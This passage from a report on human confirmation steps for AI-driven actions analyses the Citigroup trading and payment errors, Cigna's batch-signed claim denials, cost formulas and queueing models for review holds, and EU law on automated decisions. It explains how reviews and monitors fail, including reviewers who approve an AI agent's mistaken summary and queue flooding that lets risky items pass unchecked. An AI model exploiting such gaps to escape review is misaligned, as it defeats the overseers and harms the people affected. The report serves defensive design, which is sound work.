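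The screen for reversing an action could ask for the reason and the legal basis, such as a contract term, a network rule or the customer's consent. If there is no legal basis, the software should send the customer a request instead of moving the money.

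## Confirmation steps at Citigroup and Cigna

In four well-documented cases, three at the US bank Citigroup and one at the US health insurer Cigna, a person had to confirm an action before it took effect, and a mistaken or disputed action went ahead anyway. As far as the public record shows, none involved a language model. The software consisted of order forms, payment systems and a list that matched medical tests with diagnoses. But a hold on an AI system's actions also ends with a person at a screen who can press a button to release the action. Unlike the experiments on reviewers, these cases involved real money. They became public because something went wrong or looked wrong, so they don't show how often a confirmation step works.

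### A $58 million sale entered as $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describe what happened.

A tool for building such orders was unavailable that morning, so the trader typed the order straight into the order-entry system. The form had separate fields for the dollar value and the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, and the system created orders to sell 349 stocks for a total of $444 billion.

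The form also displayed a value for the whole order, based on the previous day's closing price. The price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader checked only this one.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. It had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader clicked the first without reading the whole list. A second pop-up, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", showed 291 remaining orders with a total value of about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

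A trading algorithm then began selling the shares in small portions, on a schedule meant to last all day. Within five minutes, an index of European shares had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. At 9:07 the trader opened a separate risk system to check that a colleague had recorded the client's trade. The system should have shown a positive position of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a negative position of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 9:10. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The Citigroup firm lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £61.6 million in total.

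### What the hard blocks stopped

The order-entry system had two kinds of hard block. One rejected any single order worth more than $2 billion, and the other rejected any single order for more than 200 million shares. Later controls in the trading system stopped more of the sale:

| Stage | Orders stopped | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mistaken entry (349 orders) | | | $444 billion |
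| Hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Refusals by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Suspensions after selling began | 242 | $163 billion | about $25 billion |

The trader cancelled what was left. Many of the suspended orders had already been partly filled, so the $1.4 billion in sales came from nearly all of the 284 orders that reached the algorithm.

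The two notices give different figures for the hard blocks. The FCA's summary mentions "two hard blocks", while the Prudential Regulation Authority counts 65 among the 711 warnings. In the FCA's fuller account, "two" refers to the two kinds of limit, which between them stopped 58 orders. Neither notice explains the 65. It may be a count of warnings, since an order that broke both limits could produce two, and seven such orders would raise 58 to 65. It could also include the seven orders that the trading system refused, but the system refused those because of missing data and closed markets, so they don't fit the description of a hard block at order entry.

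By any count, the hard blocks stopped more than half of the mistaken sale and let through over 3,000 times what the trader had intended. They checked each order separately, and most of the 349 orders were under both limits. The London desk had no hard block on the orders' total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by the time of the error. The FCA concludes that the same control in London would have cancelled all the orders.

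Citigroup added the $4 billion limit in London eleven days after the error. It also cut the limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million. The lower limit would have helped, but it could not have replaced a limit on the total, because 291 orders of $250 million each still come to about $73 billion. An AI system that pays invoices also needs limits on both single payments and the total, because if it misreads a column and multiplies every invoice in a batch by ten, each payment may look plausible even though the total is absurd.

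A $4 billion limit is still very loose for this trade. It is about 69 times the intended $58 million, so an order mistakenly entered at ten times the intended size would pass. A tighter hard block would also stop genuine large trades, and people would soon ask for exceptions. One way to avoid this is to set two limits. If the manufacturer normally pays about $200,000 of invoices a day, its payment service might hold any batch above $400,000 for a finance manager and reject any batch above $2 million.

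The slow selling schedule probably limited the damage more than either pop-up did. The algorithm had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion when the trader cancelled the order after 14 minutes. The schedule was meant to get a fair average price, but it also gave the trader time to notice the mistake. A company can build in a similar delay by releasing a large batch of payments in portions and checking the account after each one.

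### Warnings that one click dismisses

The mistaken sale triggered the system's soft block on the total, which was set at $100 million. This was the one warning that could have shown the trader exactly what was wrong, but because the price feed was down, it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" is the total value of the orders). According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, it was also at the bottom of the list, below hundreds of warnings about individual stocks.

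Missing data therefore disabled two checks, and the system let the order continue past both. A check that can't calculate its result should stop the action until someone supplies the missing figure. When a screen has no price for a value, it should leave the value blank and mark it unavailable. The placeholder of −1 was worse than a blank because it produced a number that looked right.

Both regulators criticised a design that let traders dismiss all the soft blocks without scrolling through them. Forced scrolling would be a weak remedy, because the trader could have paged through the roughly 40 screens, at 18 lines each, without reading them. A shorter list would help more. The system could have combined the hundreds of warnings about single stocks into one line, put the total at the top, and required the trader to answer any warning about the total separately and give a reason.

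Citigroup had some evidence that people were routinely dismissing warnings. In August 2020, its internal auditors reported that nobody monitored whether overrides of soft blocks in this system were appropriate. That November, a trader in the same business line closed a pop-up that correctly warned of an unintended price limit, and explained that such pop-ups appeared often because of data problems. A company that logs every override can find the warnings that staff nearly always dismiss, then fix or remove them.

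The second pop-up's failure is harder to explain, since it was short and showed the correct figure. The same trader had entered the order, checked it, dismissed the warnings and confirmed the result, so every human check depended on one person's belief that the order was for $58 million. A confirmation might work better if the user had to enter the intended total before seeing the system's figure. The trader would presumably have typed 58 million, and the system could have rejected the order because the two figures differed.

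The people who were supposed to watch the trading also failed to catch the problem in time. The team responsible was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48, eight minutes before the pop-up. That desk didn't escalate the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. It was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and didn't realise that its own firm might be the cause. A separate monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later.

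### $81 trillion instead of $280

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 during an internal transfer. The amount was more than any bank in the world holds, which made the mistake far more obvious than the London trader's. Unlike the trader's order, the transfer had a second person to check it.

Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that a payments employee missed the error, as did a second official assigned to check the transaction before it went through the next business day. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the transfer posted, and Citigroup reversed the transfer several hours later. No money left the bank, according to Quartz, and Citigroup reported the error to US regulators as a "near miss".

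A second approver is supposed to catch typing errors like this one but didn't here, and the news reports give no reason. The second official may have looked only at the account number, or assumed that a colleague had already checked the amount. A second person can repeat the first one's mistake, as a second model can, especially if they see only what the first one typed.

The third employee had different evidence, the account balance. A balance reflects every entry in an account, so a wrong entry makes it wrong even if the entry looks normal on its own form. The London trader also found the mistake through a figure from another system, after approving the order on two screens. In both cases, comparing the result with an independent expectation worked better than reviewing the proposal again.

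A balance check after posting has two limitations. First, it may come too late. Ninety minutes was soon enough for Citigroup because the $81 trillion stayed on its own books, where it could reverse the entry, but that may be too long if $48,200 has gone to a stranger's account. Second, the check detects wrong amounts much better than wrong recipients. If the manufacturer pays a fraudster, its bank balance and unpaid invoices both fall by $48,200, so the books still balance and the error stays hidden until the supplier complains.

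Part of this check can move to before the commit. The payment service can calculate what each balance would be after the payment and hold anything that would produce an impossible or very unusual result. For typing errors, the second person can also work from the source. In outline:

```
second_check(record, reviewer):
    show the customer's original request
    do not show the amount that the first person entered
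    typed = amount entered by the reviewer
    if typed == record.amount:   continue to approval
    else:                        hold, and show both amounts
```

Two people are unlikely to read a request for $280 and both type $81 trillion. Having the reviewer type the amount separately also works when an AI system is the maker, because the reviewer reads the amount from the invoice rather than from the system's summary. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so it suits large or unusual payments. It would not expose the false bank details in the invoice example, because the reviewer would copy them from the fraudster's document.

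### Three approvals and the Revlon payment

A second or third approver also adds little when everyone misunderstands what the software will do. In August 2020, Citigroup's main bank, Citibank, was handling payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders only the interest due but also sent them the full principal, for a total of nearly $900 million.

Three people had approved the transaction. They believed that a setting in the loan software would keep the principal inside the bank, but they had filled in only one of the three required fields. Each could have checked the form against the instructions as they understood them and found nothing wrong. Retyping the amount would not have caught the error either, because the problem was where the money would go.

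Getting the money back depended on the lenders and then on the courts. According to the law firm Choate, lenders who received about $385 million agreed to return it, while fund managers acting for others refused to return more than $500 million. In February 2021 a federal trial court sided with those who refused. It relied on a New York rule called discharge for value, which can let a creditor keep a mistaken payment of money it is owed.

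Citibank won on appeal in September 2022. In *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the rule didn't protect the lenders because they were not yet entitled to repayment when the money arrived and because they had notice of the mistake. Mayer Brown (2022) explains that the circumstances were unusual enough to alert the lenders, and that the court called the earlier result a "huge windfall".

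The ruling is only limited reassurance for a company that pays by mistake. Citibank spent two years in court over a payment that nobody had meant to make. The decision also depended on facts about this debt. The lenders would have had a much better case for keeping the money if the principal had been due that day and nothing had looked odd. A manufacturer that pays a genuine invoice twice is in a different position, because the supplier is owed the money only once.

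The approvers needed to see the effect of the transaction, calculated from the instructions the software was about to send. A line such as "$900 million will leave the bank today; interest due today is far less" would have shown them they were wrong. A hard block could make the same comparison without relying on anyone's attention. The software would take the amount due from the loan agreement, add up the payments to outside accounts, and refuse to send more than was due. If the bank wanted to repay a loan early, a person would have to enter that decision separately.

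If an AI agent misunderstands a payment tool, its summary will contain the same mistake, so three reviewers who rely on the summary could all approve the payment.

### Denials signed in batches at Cigna

The people at Citigroup failed to notice mistakes. The dispute about Cigna is over whether its doctors reviewed the decisions at all.

Cigna's PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) system compares the test or treatment on a claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If they match, Cigna can pay automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to one of the company's medical directors, a doctor whose signature makes the denial official. Formally, this is a hold state with a qualified and named reviewer.

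ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that, according to internal documents, Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims at this hold in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor described signing 50 at a time in ten seconds. Another medical director rejected 121,000 claims in those two months, or about 2,000 a day including weekends. Former employees said that the doctors signed without opening patients' files. Cigna sent each doctor a monthly scorecard with the number of cases handled.

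One of the denials was for a $350 blood test. The patient, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, had bone pain, and the test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, a different Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which only a test could have established. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found that the test was justified. This took seven months.

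In one document, Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal. If 5% of the people whose claims Cigna had wrongly denied appealed, and all of them won, 950 of every 1,000 mistaken denials would still stand. The small number of appeals therefore doesn't show that the denials were right. A congressional committee looked at a related figure in May 2023. According to ProPublica, people in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance, and about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. The 80% rate can't be applied directly to PxDx, which covers payment after treatment, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

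Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx was built to speed up payment for routine screenings and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews happened after treatment, so nobody lost care. The former executive who developed the system argued that denying unneeded care lowers costs for everyone, and that Cigna would have to hire many more doctors to review each rejection by hand.

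### The case against Cigna in court

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, and could approve the denial if they agreed with it. It also says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that written policies based on medical research let doctors work efficiently. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

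Judge Dale Drozd narrowed the case in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Cigna had evidence that the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs never went through PxDx, and the plaintiffs had none to the contrary, so those three could not challenge its use. The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' legal claims for the unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to payment.

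The remaining plaintiffs can still argue that Cigna broke its duty to follow their plans, which promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. According to Courthouse News, the judge said that an interpretation in which a medical director "pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. Two of these plaintiffs can also argue that Cigna broke California's unfair competition law. At this stage the judge had to assume the plaintiffs' account was true, so the ruling doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

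No trial has settled that question. The two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) on 24 August 2026, and by then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The filing proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent everyone affected, and proposed that arguments on that request run until March 2027. An existing order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

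### Minimum conditions for a review

Much of the disagreement is about what a doctor needs to see. If a denial depends only on whether two codes match, as Cigna suggests in its defence, a doctor who looks at the same codes repeats the computer's comparison. The signature then adds little, and the insurer would be more honest to call the decision automatic. But the codes aren't enough if the denial depends on whether the patient needed the test. In van Terheyden's case, the outside doctor changed the outcome after reading the medical record.

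An insurer that uses AI to propose denials can make its software refuse a signature unless certain conditions hold. Legal tests for meaningful human involvement may demand more, but the software could start with these:

```
sign_denial(claim, doctor):
    require the claim has the evidence this decision needs
    require doctor has opened that evidence
    require doctor has written a reason specific to this claim
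    require doctor has signed fewer than 240 denials today
    claim.status = "denied"
```

The limit of 240 assumes two minutes per claim and an eight-hour day. Some claims need much longer, so the insurer should set the limit by timing careful reviews. At two minutes each, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 10,000 hours, or roughly 30 doctors working full-time for the two months. A manager can do this calculation before launching the system to check whether the planned review is possible.

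The conditions apply only to denials. The insurer can still immediately pay a claim that matches the list, which keeps the benefit Cigna describes. If evidence is missing, the claim stays open while the insurer asks for it. If a careful review would cost more than the claim is worth, the insurer can pay without one. ProPublica reports that the usual process for a denial can cost a few hundred dollars, and that Cigna simply paid many small claims before PxDx.

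A doctor can open a file without reading it and paste the same reason into every claim, so the software can confirm only that a review was possible. To check the quality of the reviews, the insurer could give a second doctor a random sample of signed denials each month, including ones that nobody appealed. The second doctor would see the medical record but not the earlier decision. The insurer should not rate either doctor more highly for working fast. If the second doctor would have approved a large share of these claims, the insurer should reopen similar denials without waiting for patients to appeal.

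## Which actions are worth holding

Careful review takes time, so a company can't hold every action. It can decide which to hold by comparing the cost of a hold with the loss it would prevent on average.

### A rule based on expected cost

Suppose an action has probability *p* of being wrong, and a wrong action costs the company an amount *L* that it can't recover. Without a hold, the average loss is *p* × *L*. If a reviewer catches a wrong action with probability *d*, a hold reduces the average loss by *d* × *p* × *L*.

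The hold also costs *c* in review time and *w* in delay. The reviewer may reject a correct action, with probability *f*, and the company then loses some value *B*, such as an early-payment discount. A hold is worth having when the loss it prevents exceeds these costs:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *w* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

For the $48,200 invoice, assume that one such payment in 500 is wrong (*p* = 0.2%), that none of the money comes back, that review and delay together cost $15, and that the reviewer never rejects a good payment (*f* = 0).

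| Share of bad payments the reviewer catches | Average loss prevented | Cost of the hold | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $77 | $15 | $62 gained |
| 13.6% | $13 | $15 | $2 lost |

These figures are illustrative, and the 13.6% comes from Anthropic's experiment with coding commands. The hold breaks even at 15.6%, so a reviewer only slightly better than Anthropic's testers would justify it.

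The other inputs matter as much. If the company recovered 38% of the money, as British businesses did on average, the better reviewer would prevent a loss of $48 instead of $77. If one in 50 changed bank accounts were fraudulent, even the weaker reviewer would prevent a loss of $131. If reviewers wrongly rejected one in 100 good invoices, losing the $964 discount each time, the cost of the hold would rise from $15 to about $25.

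If automatic checks already run, *p* should include only the bad payments that get past them, and *d* should be the share of those payments that the reviewer catches.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, derive a similar rule, under which a system should send a case to a person when the expected cost of automating it is at least the review fee plus the cost of making the queue longer. They assume reviewers never make mistakes, so the rule has no *d* or *f*. Unlike a fixed $15, the rule lets the cost of delay change with the length of the queue.

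### How delay grows with the queue

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, items that arrive at random moments, and review times that vary randomly around an average. If the reviewer can handle *μ* items an hour and *λ* arrive, the average item takes 1/(*μ* − *λ*) hours from arrival to decision. For a reviewer who handles 12 an hour:

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Total delay that each extra item causes |
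|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours | 48 hours |
| 12 or more | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

A 15% increase in arrivals, from 10 to 11.5 an hour, makes the average item take four times as long. The last column adds the item's own time to the total delay it causes for the items behind it, which comes to *μ*/(*μ* − *λ*)² hours.

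Suppose five minutes of review costs $6 and each hour of delay costs $3. At 10 arrivals an hour, as in the example, the delay costs $9 and the hold costs $15. At 11.5 arrivals an hour, the delay costs $144 and the hold costs $150, about twice the loss that even the good reviewer prevents. The company should then take less valuable items out of the queue, which lowers the cost of delay for the rest, rather than pay the $48,200 without review.

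Uneven review times make the wait longer still. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait before review starts:

wait = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*)/2 × *m*

Here *ρ* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, *m* is the average review time, and *v* is the variance of review times divided by *m*². Suppose nine invoices in ten take two minutes and the tenth takes 32 minutes because the reviewer has to reach the supplier by phone. The average review still takes five minutes, but at 10 arrivals an hour the average time to a decision rises from 30 minutes to 58. Giving the phone checks to a second person would stop them from delaying routine invoices.

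A deadline can turn this delay into rejected payments. *SARC* (2026), a framework for enforcing rules on AI agents, gives the example of a company that holds purchase orders of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds, then denies any still waiting. In the simple queue with 10 arrivals an hour, about 72% of items take longer than that, so most good orders would expire. *SARC* concludes that a company can't set its escalation rule separately from its staffing.

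A manager can estimate the current delay by dividing the backlog by the number of records reviewed per hour. With 60 records waiting and 12 reviewed an hour, a new record waits about five hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a design for institutions that review AI output, uses the same relationship to argue for limiting what enters the queue. It caps review time in each period, so a surge of submissions can't force reviewers to rush.

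### Research on deferring to people

Researchers use the term "learning to defer" for the problem of when an algorithm should pass a decision to a person. Much of the early work assumed that asking a person carries a fixed penalty and takes no time. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) adds a queue of social media posts awaiting review.

Platforms commonly remove posts whose predicted harm is above one fixed threshold, keep those below a lower one, and send the middle group to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng point out that this ignores how uncertain each prediction is. A post outside the middle group may belong to a type whose harm varies widely, so a person would learn more by reviewing it than by reviewing a middle post of a type whose harm hardly varies. Fixed thresholds also send reviewers too many posts when they are busy and too few when they are idle.

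The rule sends a post to review if the expected loss from leaving it to the software exceeds the estimated loss from delay. That estimate depends on how many similar posts are already waiting. The average loss, compared with an idealised benchmark, provably grows with the square root of how long posts stay relevant. If the platform relies only on AI or only on people, the loss grows at least in proportion to that time.

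The result applies only partly to payments. In the model, the software's decision takes effect while the post waits for review, and a reviewer can reverse it later. A payment to a stranger can't be reversed that way. The model also assumes that reviewers are always right.

Wang and Rachev simulated a moderation team that received more work than it could review. A fixed threshold for sending tasks to reviewers had an average cost of 58.37, compared with 27.00 for one that adjusted to the queue and 26.05 for one that also adjusted when the AI became less reliable. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of adjusting, because the fixed threshold left reviewers almost idle, with an average of 0.22 tasks in the system. Under the published settings, a fixed cutoff of 0.3 on the risk score would have sent them about 4.2 tasks a minute, which is within their capacity of at least six.

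Raising the threshold when the queue is long means that riskier drafts go unchecked. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the most efficient reviewer stops checking drafts with less than a 33% chance of error, up from about 11%. A fraudster could exploit this by flooding the queue with harmless invoices before sending a false one. A company can prevent that by listing actions that always need review, however long the queue. If those alone exceed the reviewers' capacity, Wang and Rachev show that no threshold can solve the problem. The company then has to hire more reviewers or accept less work.

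Who reviews each case also matters. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) notes that a method that ignores capacity would send every case to the best fraud analyst, who should instead get the cases their colleagues would probably get wrong. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) built a system that predicts each analyst's chance of error and assigns cases to minimise the cost of mistakes within each person's work limit. They tested it on teams of nine simulated analysts. At the manufacturer, the clerk who knows the suppliers best would review the changed bank accounts.

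Several AI agents may also share one reviewer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) proves that a policy that scores each agent's question separately can't always find the best order, which depends on all the questions waiting. In 864 synthetic cases, the paper's method cost 18% to 31% less on average than three standard rules. The agents in the study asked for missing information, and they could keep searching and withdraw a question if they found the answer. An AI system with a held invoice could likewise look for a delivery note while it waits, but it shouldn't be able to withdraw the hold.

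### Choosing what to hold

A company rarely knows *p* and *L* for each action, so it uses signs that are easier to observe:

| Sign | What it helps estimate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Large amount | The size of the loss | Many small bad payments |
| Hard to reverse | The share of the loss that is permanent | How likely or serious a mistake is |
| New payee or account | The chance of fraud | Duplicate payments to known suppliers |
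| Model uncertainty | The chance of error | Mistakes the model is confident about |
| Random selection | The error rate across all actions | Most individual mistakes |

If *p* = 0.2%, *d* = 80%, a hold costs $15 and none of the money is recoverable, the rule justifies holding payments above $9,375. If 2% of payments to new accounts are bad, the threshold for those payments falls to about $940. A single limit for all payments would therefore be too strict for familiar accounts or too loose for new ones.

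Reversibility also has to be weighed against the amount at stake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends approval for every irreversible action, including purchases, but a $30 purchase isn't worth $15 of review. A large payment can be fairly safe if the money is recoverable. For example, if the manufacturer pays its real supplier $48,200 twice, the supplier owes the second payment back. If the manufacturer permanently loses 5% of such payments, *L* is $2,410 and a hold prevents about $4 of loss.

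Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a bank can let a customer pay someone on their trusted list without proving their identity again, but the customer must prove it again to change the list. A manufacturer could apply the same rule to its supplier file.

A model's confidence is useful only if it matches results, so about one in 100 of the payments it rates as 1% likely to be wrong should turn out to be wrong. The European rules include a check of this kind, which lets a bank skip authentication based on a risk score only while its fraud rate stays at or below a reference rate. The EU is replacing the law behind these rules, and the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026, as Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks*.

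### Limits on running totals

Someone can evade a limit on single payments by keeping each payment just below it. Suppose the manufacturer releases payments under $9,000 without review, and a fraudster sends six invoices for $8,900 each, or $53,400 in total. Holding each payment would cost $15 and prevent an average loss of $14, so under the rule all six go through.

The rule fails here because it treats linked payments as independent. If one of the invoices is false, the others probably are too, and a reviewer who catches one can stop the rest. The payment service should therefore add each payment to those already made and apply the rule to the total.

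The European regulation lets a bank skip authentication for an online payment of up to €30 if the customer's earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. For contactless payments in shops, the limits are €50 per payment and either €150 in total or five payments.

Both counts restart only when the customer authenticates again. A manufacturer could similarly limit how much its system pays one supplier between human reviews of that supplier. With a $20,000 limit, the third $8,900 invoice would go on hold. A daily limit that resets at midnight is weaker, because a system can spend the full amount just before midnight and again just after.

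The company needs totals for each bank account as well as each supplier, since a fraudster can use several names with one account. It also needs a total for the whole AI system, to catch faults that affect many suppliers at once.

### Why review a random sample

If reviewers see only the payments that look risky, the company never learns how often the other payments are wrong. Lykouris and Weng's content moderation system therefore sends some posts to review mainly because the reviewer's answer would improve later decisions. It keeps at most one such post waiting at a time to protect review capacity.

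Blocking actions creates the opposite gap. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* points out that a company that declines a purchase may never find out whether it was fraudulent. If the manufacturer automatically rejected every payment to a changed account, it would need to phone some of those suppliers to learn how many legitimate payments it was refusing.

A sample has to be large to reveal rare mistakes. If 0.2% of payments were wrong, a random sample of 1,500 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no mistakes. Reviewers also miss some mistakes in the sample, so the company should also count those that suppliers and auditors report later.

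Most of this review can happen after payment, which avoids delay. Reviewing a random 2% before payment would make the system harder to game, since a fraudster can't avoid it by choosing a smaller amount. But the protection is modest, because someone who submits six false invoices would have only an 11% chance of having any of them reviewed before payment.

### What the formula leaves out

Average loss isn't enough to decide whether to hold a transfer when a single loss could bankrupt the company. Suppose a type of transfer has a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million. A good reviewer would prevent an average loss of $8 per transfer, so under the rule a $15 hold isn't worth it. But a company that makes 10,000 such transfers a year has about a 1% chance each year of losing $10 million. If that loss would bankrupt the company, it should hold every transfer of that size. The company also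 couldn't confirm the one-in-a-million figure from its own records.

The result also depends on whose losses the formula counts. An insurer that wrongly denies a claim keeps money it owes, so if *L* covered only the insurer's losses, there would be little reason to review denials. *L* has to include the household's loss, and the same bill may do more harm to people who are ill or short of money. These people may also never appeal, so the insurer should estimate *p* from a random sample of denials, not from successful appeals.

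Some rights don't fit the formula at all. *SARC* shows why assigning them a very high price doesn't solve the problem. If a risky action gains *G* when it goes well and costs a penalty *M* when it breaks a rule, it still pays on average whenever the chance of breaking the rule is below *G*/(*G* + *M*). Suppose an insurer saves $122 by skipping a review and counts each unlawful denial as a $100,000 loss. Skipping the review comes out ahead as long as fewer than about one denial in 820 is unlawful. A higher penalty lowers that figure but never to zero. Where a person has a right to human review, the software should require it before doing any arithmetic:

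```
route(action):
    if a hard rule forbids it:                   block
    if a rule requires a person:                 hold
    if a running total would pass its limit:     hold
    if p * d * L > c + w + (1 - p) * f * B:      hold
    otherwise:                                   commit

(review a random 2% later)
```

### Five actions compared

The table applies the formula to five actions. The refund's error rate comes from the earlier online shop example, and all the other figures are invented. Review time costs $72 an hour.

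| Action | *p* | *d* | *L* | Loss prevented | Cost of a hold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $48,200 to a new account | 0.2% | 80% | $48,200 | $77 | $15 | Hold and phone the supplier |
| Pay $48,200 to the account on file | 0.2% | 80% | $2,410 | $4 | $15 | Pay, within a total for the supplier |
| Refund $30 to the original card | 0.5% | 80% | $30 | $0.12 | $2.40 | Refund, within a daily total |
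| Freeze an account that a thief seems to be emptying | 10% | 80% | $100 | $8 | $906 | Freeze, then review at once |
| Deny an $8,000 water-damage claim | 5% | 50% | $8,000 | $200 | $122 | Hold for a claims handler |

A mistaken freeze costs the customer about $100 in inconvenience. Waiting for a reviewer costs far more, because there is a 90% chance that the theft is real and the thief could take another $1,000 before the reviewer answers. Review time adds $6.

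Holding the denial costs $122: $36 for half an hour of review, $10 for delay and $76 for the chance that the handler wrongly overturns a correct denial (*f* = 1%, *B* = $8,000). If the handler caught only 25% of wrong denials, the hold would prevent $100 of loss, less than it costs, and would fail the test. The insurer should then give the handler better evidence or more time, because sending the denials out unreviewed would leave households to find every mistake themselves.

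## What the law requires and who bears the loss

A company can decide whether a hold is worthwhile only where the law leaves it a choice. In the EU, an insurer may have to have a person review a claim denial even if the costs of the review outweigh its benefits. Few laws require a person to approve an ordinary business payment. For payments, the law mainly determines who bears the loss when something goes wrong, and a confirmation step can change who that is.

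### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them about as seriously. Refusing an insurance claim has a legal effect because it withholds a payment under a contract.

A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to health data and other sensitive data. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it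 even if nobody complains.

The contract exception is narrow. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. An insurer that already employs claims handlers would struggle to show that it needs to refuse claims automatically.

Germany's use of the second exception suits the design of holds. Its data protection act lets insurers decide a claim automatically when they grant the customer's request. Insurers can refuse automatically only in a narrow group of cases that depend on binding fee schedules for medical treatment.

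The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A later draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appears to leave the change out, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The original text applies until lawmakers adopt an amendment.

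### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what data it held about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the decisions.

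If the CJEU had accepted SCHUFA's argument that it had decided nothing, nobody would have had to explain the loan refusal, since the lender generally wouldn't have known how the score worked. The court prevented this by treating the score itself as an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low enough score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The CJEU left that court to decide whether German law authorised the scoring.

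The judges didn't say how heavily a lender must rely on a score to count as relying on it "strongly". The same question appears in a commentary on Mondaq, a site for legal articles. Following the score in almost all cases was enough, but a lender that followed it in 60% of cases would be harder to judge.

The ruling matters for holds because a decision can count as automated even when a person formally makes it. Suppose an insurer buys its leak classifications from an outside firm and its claims handlers follow them 98% of the time. The outside firm might then be making automated decisions, even though a handler signs every letter. The comparison is inexact because SCHUFA's score described a person and the classification describes a leak. If the insurer runs its own AI system, it has both the model and the file, so it can't pass the duty to explain to someone else. The main question is then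 whether the handler really took part in the decision.

### When a confirmation counts

Under the clearest official test, set out in the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all relevant data. A company can't avoid Article 22 through token human involvement, such as an employee who routinely applies the software's result without influencing it.

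In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion about Uber, which had blocked drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic. If Cigna's doctors really spent 1.2 seconds on each denial, their reviews would probably fail this test too, although EU law doesn't govern those claims.

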